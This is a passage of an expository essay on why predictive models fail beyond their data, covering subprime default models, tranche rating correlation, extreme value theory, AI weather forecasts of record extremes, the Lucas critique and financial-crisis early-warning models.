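Part of that shortfall may have come from a change in who received loans. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) attributes this change to securitisation, the practice of pooling loans and selling them to investors. Lenders can pass on "hard" information about a borrower, such as a credit score, to an investor. They can also gather "soft" information, such as a loan officer's sense that the applicant may soon lose a job. Investors cannot verify soft information and won't pay extra for it, so a lender who plans to sell the loan has little reason to collect it.

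Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them would default. A lender that checks applicants carefully rejects 15 of those 20, so 5 of its 85 borrowers default, or 5.9%. If the lender stops checking and lends to all 100, 20 default, or 20%. A model trained on the years when the lender checked still predicts 5.9%, because the credit scores are the same.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised relatively few, and used it to predict defaults on loans from 2001–06. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, small down payments or little documentation, for whom soft information (what a lender learns about a borrower beyond the recorded data) matters most. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of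 the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to use little else.

Checks by Rajan and colleagues support this explanation. When they used early low-documentation loans to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the errors averaged about zero. Their main model predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001–04, when house prices were still rising. About half the error remained after they added later changes in state house prices and refitted the model on more recent loans.

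The shift is an example of the Lucas critique, which holds that a statistical relationship can break down when people change their behaviour. But securitisation can't be the only reason default models fail. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested logistic regressions and machine-learning models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016. Both kinds could be very inaccurate on loans from years they weren't trained on, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Training on a mix of economic conditions generally made the regressions more stable but did little to stabilise a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Gerardi and colleagues note that no research had yet separated the effect of worse lending from that of a misjudged response to falling prices.

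### How a small error in correlation made safe bonds risky

To rate the bonds, the agencies had to estimate how often borrowers would default together as well as how often each would default. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows why with an example of two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both default, which happens 1% of the time (10% × 10%) if the defaults are independent. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than a single bond.

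For a default probability p and a default correlation ρ, the general formula is:

chance that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is 10%, the probability that the senior tranche fails is 1% + 9% × ρ. If an agency assumes a correlation of zero but the true correlation is 0.1, the tranche fails 1.9% of the time, nearly twice the 1% the agency expects.

A national fall in house prices creates this kind of correlation. Suppose each of the two bonds has a 10% chance of default when prices rise and a 50% chance when they fall, that the bonds default independently in either case, and that prices have a 5% chance of falling. Both bonds then default with probability 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.2%. The possibility of a fall raises each bond's risk only from 10% to 12%, and the correlation is only about 0.07, but the senior tranche's risk more than doubles, from 1% to 2.2%. An analyst whose data included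 no fall would have measured a correlation of zero.

Pooling tranches and dividing them again magnifies errors in the assumed default probability and correlation. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a 5% default probability over five years and a correlation of 0.2 within each pool. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them again, and the new middle tranche earned AAA, the highest rating. Raising only the correlation, from 0.2 to 0.4, lowered that rating to the B range, well below investment grade. Raising only the default probability, from 5% to 10%, halved the new tranche's expected payoff.

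The senior tranches of the original pools were much sturdier. Doubling the default probability lowered their rating but reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%. The worst damage was in the repackaged bonds, which had become common. Between 1998 and 2006, the share of such securities built from other structured products rose from 2.6% to 55% by value.

The simulation also assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. If a nationwide fall in house prices hit all 40 pools together, the new AAA tranche's default risk could approach the 2.1% risk of the tranches inside it, and dividing them a second time would add almost no safety.

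### How many institutions came to share the error

An investor who bought a bond because it was rated AAA also relied on the rating agency's estimates of default and correlation. Coval and colleagues report that 37,000 structured products in the United States alone had an AAA rating by mid-2007. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

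The rating agencies Moody's, S&P and Fitch also used similar methods, all versions of a "copula" model. The model draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per borrower, and counts a default whenever a number falls below a threshold. In the most popular version, the correlation between any two borrowers depends on a single parameter. Moody's model for rating mortgage bonds linked mortgages in different states through the national economy. It therefore allowed for a national fall in house prices, but the expected size of that fall was too small.

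The bank that challenged S&P's loss estimate was still as optimistic about subprime bonds as S&P was, but for a different reason. Its analysts thought a national fall in house prices was unlikely, while S&P thought a fall would do little harm. Anyone who compared only their conclusions would have seen two independent opinions that agreed.

The ratings then failed together. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage bonds and 1,900 repackaged ones on a single day in January 2008. The investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of repackaged bonds in 2007, and 27 of them later fell to junk.

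### Incentives or missing data?

Many accounts blame incentives more than gaps in the data. Issuers paid the rating agencies for ratings, and structured products supplied 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. Calomiris (2008) attributes unwise investments to a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate investigators' report, found that Moody's and S&P knew about mortgage fraud, lax lending and unsustainable house prices but did not adequately account for them in their models. Both agencies issued public warnings as early as 2003 but kept giving inflated ratings until July 2007, according to the same report. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*.

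Moody's had a different explanation. In his testimony, Weill (2010) named the national fall in house prices as the most important factor and called its size and speed unprecedented. Moody's was under investigation for its ratings and had an interest in saying so, but independent researchers also stress beliefs about prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that both insiders and outsiders greatly overestimated how much prices would rise. The Bet On It blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, which summarises their case, attributes a set of 2005 forecasts of losses under different price paths to Lehman Brothers. Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders knew what was coming and passed the losses to others.

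That evidence is weaker against Calomiris's version, in which a manager can earn fees on a client's risky bonds without being sure that they will fail. Missing data alone can't explain S&P's low estimate either, since a bank's analysts assumed the same price fall and predicted more than twice the losses. The two explanations also reinforce each other. Gerardi and colleagues point out that the forecasts depended heavily on the choice of model. Because the data included no national fall in prices, several models were defensible, and an agency with a commercial reason to be optimistic could choose the one that predicted the fewest defaults.

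## Forecasting events stronger than any in the record

Before 2008, anyone predicting the effect of a national fall in US house prices had to extend a curve past the end of the data, and the answer depended heavily on which curve they chose. Engineers and insurers have the same problem with floods, storms and heatwaves, and a branch of statistics called extreme value theory helps them choose the curve. Weather is also good for testing how AI models behave past the end of their data, because local records are broken every year and forecasters can check each forecast within days.

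### Extending the tail of a record

A common method in extreme value theory sets a high threshold and studies only the observations above it. For many different processes, the amounts by which these observations exceed a high enough threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Once an observation has passed the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than y is

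(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β reflects the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is close to zero, the chance of an excess larger than y halves with each fixed increase in y. If ξ is positive, the chance falls more slowly, so very large events are rare but not negligible, as with stock market losses. If ξ is negative, no observation can exceed the threshold by more than −β/ξ.

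Planners usually want a return level. The 200-year level, for example, is the value that observations exceed once in 200 years on average. If observations pass a threshold u on λ days a year, the T-year level is

u + (β/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1)

Suppose a town has 50 years of daily rainfall data. Rain exceeded 50 mm on 100 of those days, by 10 mm on average, and the best estimate of ξ is 0.1. The standard error of that estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.11 for n = 100 days, so at 95% confidence the shape could be anything from about −0.1 to 0.3. Keeping the average excess at 10 mm, these shapes give very different answers:

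| Shape ξ | 200-year rainfall | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 100 mm | 160 mm |
| 0.1 | 124 mm | none |
| 0.3 | 167 mm | none |

A day with 167 mm of rain could therefore be the town's 200-year event or physically impossible, and 50 years of data is too little to tell which. If the town builds drains for 124 mm and ξ is 0.3, rain will overwhelm them about every 58 years. Halving the standard error would take 200 years of data. Lowering the threshold would provide more days immediately, but they would be ordinary wet days, for which the formula may not hold.

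The formula also assumes that one unchanged mechanism produces both the moderately heavy rain in the record and the heaviest rain to come. If all 100 wet days came from thunderstorms, they contain no information about a tropical cyclone that reaches the town once a century. A changing climate also breaks the assumption, because it shifts the curve. Extreme value theory can therefore help estimate tail events from a mechanism already in the record, but it cannot help with a new mechanism.

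Extreme events can break previous records by wide margins. The 2021 heatwave in western North America beat the previous record in Portland, Oregon, by 5°C (Watson 2022, *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*). Researchers estimated its return period at about 1,000 years, even in today's warmer climate.

### What trees and neural networks do past the end of their data

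A decision tree predicts by averaging training cases, so its prediction cannot exceed the largest value in the data. Random forests have the same limit, which is why Watson advises against using them where unprecedented events matter.

Many neural networks have no fixed ceiling on their predictions because they use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs consists of many straight pieces joined together, and past the end of the data the last piece continues in a straight line. Its slope need not match the trend in the data. Networks built from functions that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, level off too.

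Suppose damage equals the square of x, and the training data cover x from 0 to 10. At x = 20 the true damage is 400. A random forest predicts at most 100, while a ReLU network that has learned the slope near x = 10 predicts about 300. Both would pass any test on data between 0 and 10.

Models can still extrapolate well enough to be useful. Watson found six studies in which machine-learning models performed reasonably well on events that happen less than once every few years. In one, researchers removed every flood larger than a five-year flood from the training data for a model of US river flows, and the model still predicted 100-year floods well. Watson warned that six studies were too few for general conclusions, and that many papers on "extremes" had tested models on events that occur every 10 to 100 days.

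### Deleting the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of extrapolation in AI weather models. The study used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. The network learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

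The researchers prepared five training sets from the years 1979–2015. The first contained all the data. The second left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data. Because a smaller training set might itself worsen the forecasts, the third left out a random quarter of the data but kept every strong storm. The fourth lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth lacked them only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

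The results for Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, were typical. The researchers ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts for each training set. When the networks were trained on all the data, or with a random quarter missing, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. When strong cyclones were left out of training, the storm weakened at first in every forecast and then stayed moderate for five days. Other tests started the forecasts after a storm had become stronger than any in the training data, and the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken back towards the range in that data.

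All 255 forecasts showed Lee as moderate, so they gave no sign that they were wrong. The usual tests would not have exposed the problem either, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The networks' training data still included low pressure, in many deep storms outside the tropics. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain why those storms did not help. In the tropics, low pressure is closely linked to high winds, because heat released by condensing water drives the storm. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their pressure is much less closely linked to their winds.

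Training on strong storms of the same kind from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that all the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and on 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Part of the remaining gap may come from having fewer training examples, since the western Pacific supplied about half of the deleted data.

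Such failures are more likely to come from the missing training examples than from AI models violating physics, which is a popular explanation. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecast winds balanced the forecast pressure, as they do in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air. The two did not balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even in the networks trained on all the data, yet those networks still predicted the storms fairly well.

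Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on only one kind of event. They expect newer models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, still lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

### Dubai's record rain

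On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. ERA5 averages rainfall over wide areas, so it shows less, 60 mm in 12 hours around the city. Its highest value there during the AI models' training years was 33 mm.

Two leading AI models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

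Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai, or it might have applied what it had learned from storms in other regions, which they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, with as much rain or more.

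To decide between these, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area ever brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They did not change Dubai's own data. The resulting model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, although it still got the large-scale winds and pressure right and its global accuracy hardly changed.

This supports translocation, but the cap replaced real examples with false ones. The altered data included storms with enough wind and moisture for 60 mm of rain but a false total of 30 mm, which in effect taught the model that such rain stops at 30 mm. A model that had been extrapolating might have learned the same false rule. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive test would require training the model from scratch without the strong storms, which they judged too expensive.

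Their other evidence against extrapolation is that GraphCast underestimates the heaviest rain even within the range of its training data, which included a storm of the same type with 126 mm in 12 hours. For the five heaviest such storms of 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead.

Rarity is one reason for this, and blurring is another. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and the usual measures of error add to the blurring. A forecast that puts a sharp burst of rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the rain that did not fall and again for the rain it missed, so a blurred forecast scores better. Blurring increases with the length of the forecast, which probably explains why FuXi's forecast exceeded Dubai's old maximum one day ahead but not five.

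### A year of broken records

Dubai was a single storm, but Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at every local record in a year in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind of 1979–2017 for each cell in each calendar month. The weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.

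They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast (HRES). Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

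Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less, and on cold records they hardly changed.

When one AI model predicted a record, the others tended to predict it too. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since accurate models would also predict the same records. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence, because all three models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Averaging the forecasts would have left most of that error in place.

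Grading forecasts only on days when a record was broken favors a forecaster who predicts a record every day, because false alarms do not count. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted false alarms as well, and HRES still did better. They also repeated the comparison using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better again, though on far fewer cases.

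### Why a mean and a single simulation are hard to compare

Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair for a different reason. AI models like these learn by minimising squared error, and the mean of all possible outcomes is the forecast that minimises it. HRES is a single simulation, so it shows one possible outcome.

Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The mean is 37.8°C. Over many such days, a model that forecasts the mean will never predict a record. A model that picks one outcome at random, with the right odds, will predict a record on 30% of days, which is how often records occur. Yet forecasting the mean gives a smaller typical error, 2.7°C against 3.9°C. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether they are judged on average error or on records, even though both use the same information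 about the weather.

This could explain why Zhang's AI models predicted too few records, but it is less clear that it explains their larger errors on record days. On days that reach 42°C, the mean is always 4.2°C too low. The random pick is exactly right on 30% of those days and 6°C too low on the rest, so its error also averages 4.2°C. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage, such as its finer grid. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-hot days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other simulations in more than 80% of cases, whereas a random pick would be warmer about half the time.

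They say the fair comparison is between ensembles, in which each system produces many forecasts to represent the range of possible outcomes. For 2022, they compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts with two AI ensembles. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial chance of a temperature close to the one recorded.

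On record days, the AI ensembles' averages were also more accurate than the physics-based average, with typical errors of 1.4–2.9°C compared with 2.8–4.1°C.

The physics-based ensemble did poorly largely because its members were too alike. A standard statistical correction, fitted to its earlier errors, cut the share of records it missed to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI models. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities of a record than the corrected ensemble did.

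The result also depends on which data are used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. For 2022, it contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI ensembles no longer consistently beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against ERA5. They still beat it when judged against 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. They gave no hint of 50–52% of the station records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The AI ensembles missed so many partly because a single station can be hotter than the grid cell around it.

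*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, concludes that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. It also reports that almost all tests on such events used AI models trained to minimise squared error, and it lists the skill of AI ensembles on these events as an open question. Its conclusion therefore applies mainly to the older kind of AI model.

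### Better tracks, weak winds

Heat is an easier case than cyclones, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the tropical cyclones of 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual path than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. It was also better at locating the strongest wind and lowest pressure.

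But its peak winds were too weak, especially in the first half of the 15-day forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%. Models often predict a cyclone's path better than its strength. A cyclone follows broad winds that are not themselves rare, so a model can predict its path without having learned much about extreme intensity.

Weak winds in a model's forecasts may come from errors in its training data rather than an inability to extrapolate. FGN learned from ERA5, which makes cyclone winds too weak, before its developers trained it further on ECMWF's operational data. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the strengths of its storms still resembled those in ERA5, so FGN may have reproduced ERA5's error. It had also learned that storms with lower pressure have stronger winds. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88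 in the operational data.

### Local records and events without any precedent

AI ensembles can beat a physics-based model on record heat, even though FourCastNet failed on unseen cyclones, because a global model has probably seen many similar hot days in other places or months. The studies by Zhang and Wessel count a heat record separately for each grid cell and month. A January temperature that is unprecedented in one valley may be normal there in March, or normal in January a few hundred kilometres to the south. In the cyclone experiment, the researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data worldwide, so FourCastNet had nothing comparable to learn from.

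The Dubai storm was a local record. The earlier example of unemployment reaching 16% for the first time in one country is also a local record, because other countries have had unemployment that high. An unemployment rate that no country has ever recorded would be closer to the cyclone experiment.

It is still unclear how much the older AI models underestimate records because they forecast a mean, and how much because they lack examples. The cyclone experiment shows that missing examples can be enough to cause failure. All 25 networks had the same design and training method, and only those with no comparable cyclones in their training data failed on strong storms. But Sun and colleagues did not train a newer AI ensemble, and Wessel and colleagues did not remove anything from the data used to train theirs.

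An experiment that combined the two could separate the explanations. Researchers would train two versions of one network, one to forecast the mean and one to produce an ensemble, each with and without strong cyclones in the training data. If forecasting the mean is the main problem, some members of the ensemble version should reach Category 5 even without strong storms in training. If missing examples are the main problem, no member should forecast a storm much stronger than the strongest in its training data. Training another pair without the strong storms of a single ocean would show how much examples from other oceans help a model forecast strong storms in that one.

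The scoring would matter as much as the training. Messori and colleagues recommend that all models start from identical conditions and that researchers judge them against observations independent of every model. The test should also include storms that stayed weak, so that an ensemble that predicts Category 5 for every storm gets no credit. Training each FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, so an ensemble version of similar size may be within reach of a university group, but repeating the work with GraphCast would take far more computing.

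If missing examples turn out to be the main problem, physics-based simulations could supply artificial storms for training. This would help only to the extent that the simulations are accurate for storms nobody has observed.

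## Predicting crises that have new causes

A relationship between two economic quantities can hold throughout the historical record and then fail because people change their behaviour. Lenders, investors and governments do this when a policy changes, and sometimes because a forecast has warned them. A hurricane, by contrast, follows the same physical laws whether or not anyone forecasts it.

### The Lucas critique

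In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models governments then used could not show what a new policy would do. The models described how people had behaved under earlier policies. But people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships the models were based on.

One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of high inflation to go with high output and low unemployment. In Lucas's account, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%:

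output above normal (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that output above normal, in percent, equals 0.5 × (inflation − the inflation firms expect). For decades inflation moves between 1% and 3%, and firms expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to those years will find that output above normal equals 0.5 × inflation − 1, which fits the data perfectly. The line implies that a government can hold output 2% above normal by permanently raising inflation to 6%. But once firms expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

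Expected inflation did not change here, just as the exchange rate did not change under the peg. The −1 included its effect, but the data had no column for it.

The slope of the line can also change, and a government that tried to exploit the curve with erratic bursts of inflation would flatten it. Suppose the slope was 0.5 because general inflation and the prices of individual products had been equally variable, so firms attributed half of any surprise to their own product. If the standard deviation of general inflation tripled, firms in Lucas's model would attribute only a tenth of a surprise to their own product, and the slope would fall to 0.1.

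Another of Lucas's examples, the investment tax credit, shows how large such errors can be. The credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. At the rates Lucas used, a $100 machine loses 15% of its value in a year, and a firm pays 14% a year for capital. Ignoring other taxes, using the machine for a year costs the firm $114 − $85 = $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price to $90, but next year's buyers will get the credit too, so the used machine also sells for 10% less. The yearly cost therefore falls only to $26.10. If the credit lasts a single year, the used machine still sells for $85 and the cost falls to $17.60. The firm saves $11.40 instead of $2.90, which makes its incentive to buy now almost four times as large.

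The standard forecasts treated every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if the credit typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five, switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as those forecasts implied. He expected delays in investment to reduce that figure somewhat.

A model with this flaw can still forecast well a few months ahead. Lucas pointed out that forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating them often and by shifting the baseline after a run of errors in one direction. This short-term accuracy was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

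Lucas thought that by modelling how people form expectations, economists could still predict how they would respond to a policy that followed a clear, well-understood rule. Many central banks now use DSGE models, which represent expectations explicitly, but these also failed in 2008. *Why they crashed too*, an *Economist* column on the work of Hendry and Mizon, attributes the failure to the assumption that the economy would keep fluctuating around its historical averages. British unemployment, however, has gone through at least four periods with different averages since 1860. Modelling expectations helps predict how people will respond to a known change in policy, but it doesn't reveal a change that nobody expects.

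### When people respond to the model

People can adapt to a forecasting model itself. Gilson (2026), in *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis — But There’s a Catch*, describes a neural network that Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale built and trained on 14 years of data, ending in 2019, about which investors hold which assets. It then predicted how investors would trade during the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Gilson says the predictions were accurate but gives no error figures.

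Coppola and Clayton want regulators to use such models alongside economic theory, because an accurate forecast of trading does not show whether an intervention would help. Investors who know that a regulator is watching certain assets might buy more of them, expecting a rescue if prices fall. They might also move their risks to a part of the financial system that the regulator cannot see, so the model would show risk falling while the true risk stayed the same or grew.

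Successful warnings can also corrupt the data for the next model. Suppose rapid credit growth leads to a crisis in 40% of cases, and a regulator who acts on every warning prevents half of those crises. The new data will show crises after only 20% of warnings. A model retrained on them will halve its estimate of the danger, even though credit growth is just as dangerous without intervention. If the regulator then stops intervening, the rate will return to 40%.

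A modeller who records each intervention can separate its effect from that of the credit boom only if the regulator sometimes did not intervene in similar conditions.

### Early-warning models and their scores

An early-warning model estimates the chance that a country will have a financial crisis in the next few years. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) compared five methods on 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. The simplest was logistic regression, which adds up weighted indicators, such as credit and house prices, and converts the total into a probability. The other four were machine-learning methods that can fit more complicated patterns.

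Each method had to predict whether a crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters later. For each quarter from 2005 to 2016, the researchers refitted the models using only what people could have known by then. In early 2006, for example, it was too soon to say whether 2004 had been the run-up to a crisis. The models could therefore learn only from quarters up to early 2003, unless a crisis had begun in the meantime.

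The score is 1 minus the share of pre-crisis quarters a model misses, minus the share of quiet quarters in which it gives a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never gives an alarm scores 0. Using all ten indicators, the methods scored as follows:

| Method | On the data used to fit it | Forward in time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
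| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The regression missed 15 of 60 pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 35 of 241 quiet ones. The random forest fitted past crises almost perfectly, but on later data its alarms were no more useful than issuing none.

A near-perfect fit should have raised suspicion, because crises depend partly on chance. Beutel and colleagues imagine that half of all cases have an 80% chance of a crisis and the other half a 20% chance. Even someone who knew these probabilities exactly would score only 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on its own training data has probably memorised chance details of that data.

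The regression did better on later data than on the data used to fit it, which suggests that the test period was fairly easy to predict. The 2008 crisis dominated that period and, like several earlier crises, followed booms in credit and house prices. Beutel and colleagues also left out crises with purely foreign origins, because models based mainly on domestic indicators could not have predicted them. The choice of indicators mattered as much as the method. With only general economic indicators, such as output, investment and inflation, all five methods did worse than never issuing a warning.

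Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) found in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* that machine learning predicted crises better than logistic regression. They used Macrohistory data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. After they removed wars, the aftermath of crises and years with missing figures, 1,249 country-years and 49 crises remained. Their best method was extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest that makes its splits partly at random. When they set each method to catch 80% of the years just before crises, the trees gave false alarms in 18% of quiet years and logistic regression in 31%.

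Bluwstein and colleagues' data included more than twice as many crises as the other study's, but their headline figures come from shuffled data. When they also tested their models forward in time, most of the advantage disappeared.

In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2020) combine the forecasts of many models and, as results come in, give more weight to those that have recently done well. They report predicting crises up to twelve quarters ahead with few false alarms relative to correct ones. The title refers to Queen Elizabeth II's visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, when she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming.

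Over a long enough period, their method is mathematically guaranteed to do about as well as the best fixed combination of the same models chosen in hindsight. But changing the models' weights cannot remove an error that they all share. Feedback is also slow, since it can take three years to learn whether a quarter preceded a crisis. Fouliard and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict a type of crisis that has never happened, such as one caused by a cyberattack.

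### How shuffled tests flatter a model

In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several groups, train a model on all but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat this for each group. Many studies assign cases to the groups at random, so a model may learn from 2007 and then "predict" 1990. It may also learn from France in 2007 and then predict Germany in 2007, which is much easier than the task forecasters faced at the time.

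Bluwstein and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance level:

| Test | Extremely randomised trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 1870–2016 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Forward in time, 1946–2016 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Forward in time, 1946–2003 only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Forward in time, 2004–2016 only | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the forward tests, no difference between methods was statistically significant. When tested on the years around the 2008 crisis, the trees and the regression performed almost equally.

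Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.81 may come from the change of period or from having less training data. To measure the effect of shuffling more directly, Bluwstein and colleagues changed only the rules for dividing the data. With no restrictions, the trees scored 0.91. Each crisis has two warning years in the data, and keeping both in the same group lowered the score to 0.87. Also keeping all countries from the same year together lowered it to 0.77.

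Most of that last drop came from the 2008 crisis, which began in the same year in 15 of the 17 countries. When the warning years for 2008 were spread across the groups, the trees could learn from some countries that global credit growth was dangerous and use that to predict the crisis in the others. When those years were all held out together, the trees had no earlier crisis from which to learn how much global credit mattered. They still beat the regression by at least four points, so their advantage on shuffled data did not come only from 2008 data leaking between groups.

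Another experiment shows that a model can exploit a leak even when its input contains no economic information. Bluwstein and colleagues took global credit growth, averaged over all countries, and shuffled its values between years. Every country still had the same value in a given year, but that value no longer measured credit growth in that year. A model using only this number scored 0.82, because the number identified the year and most countries entered the 2008 crisis together. The researchers avoided the problem in their main analysis by leaving each country out of its own global average.

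Forward tests also have weaknesses. They contain few crises, and one global crisis can decide the result. Governments revise their statistics, so the figures for 2006 in today's databases may differ from those available in 2006. Fouliard and colleagues therefore repeated their test for France and the United Kingdom with the figures as first published, which left them far fewer indicators.

When researchers choose their indicators, they also already know which crises happened, and a forward test doesn't correct for that. Fouliard and colleagues reply that anyone who had read Irving Fisher's 1933 theory of debt and depressions would have chosen much the same indicators. This is a fair defence of choosing credit and asset prices, but a weaker one of the many smaller choices in any study. In their forward test, for example, Bluwstein and colleagues tried two ways of balancing crisis and quiet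 years and reported the better result for each method.

### Vulnerability, timing and trigger

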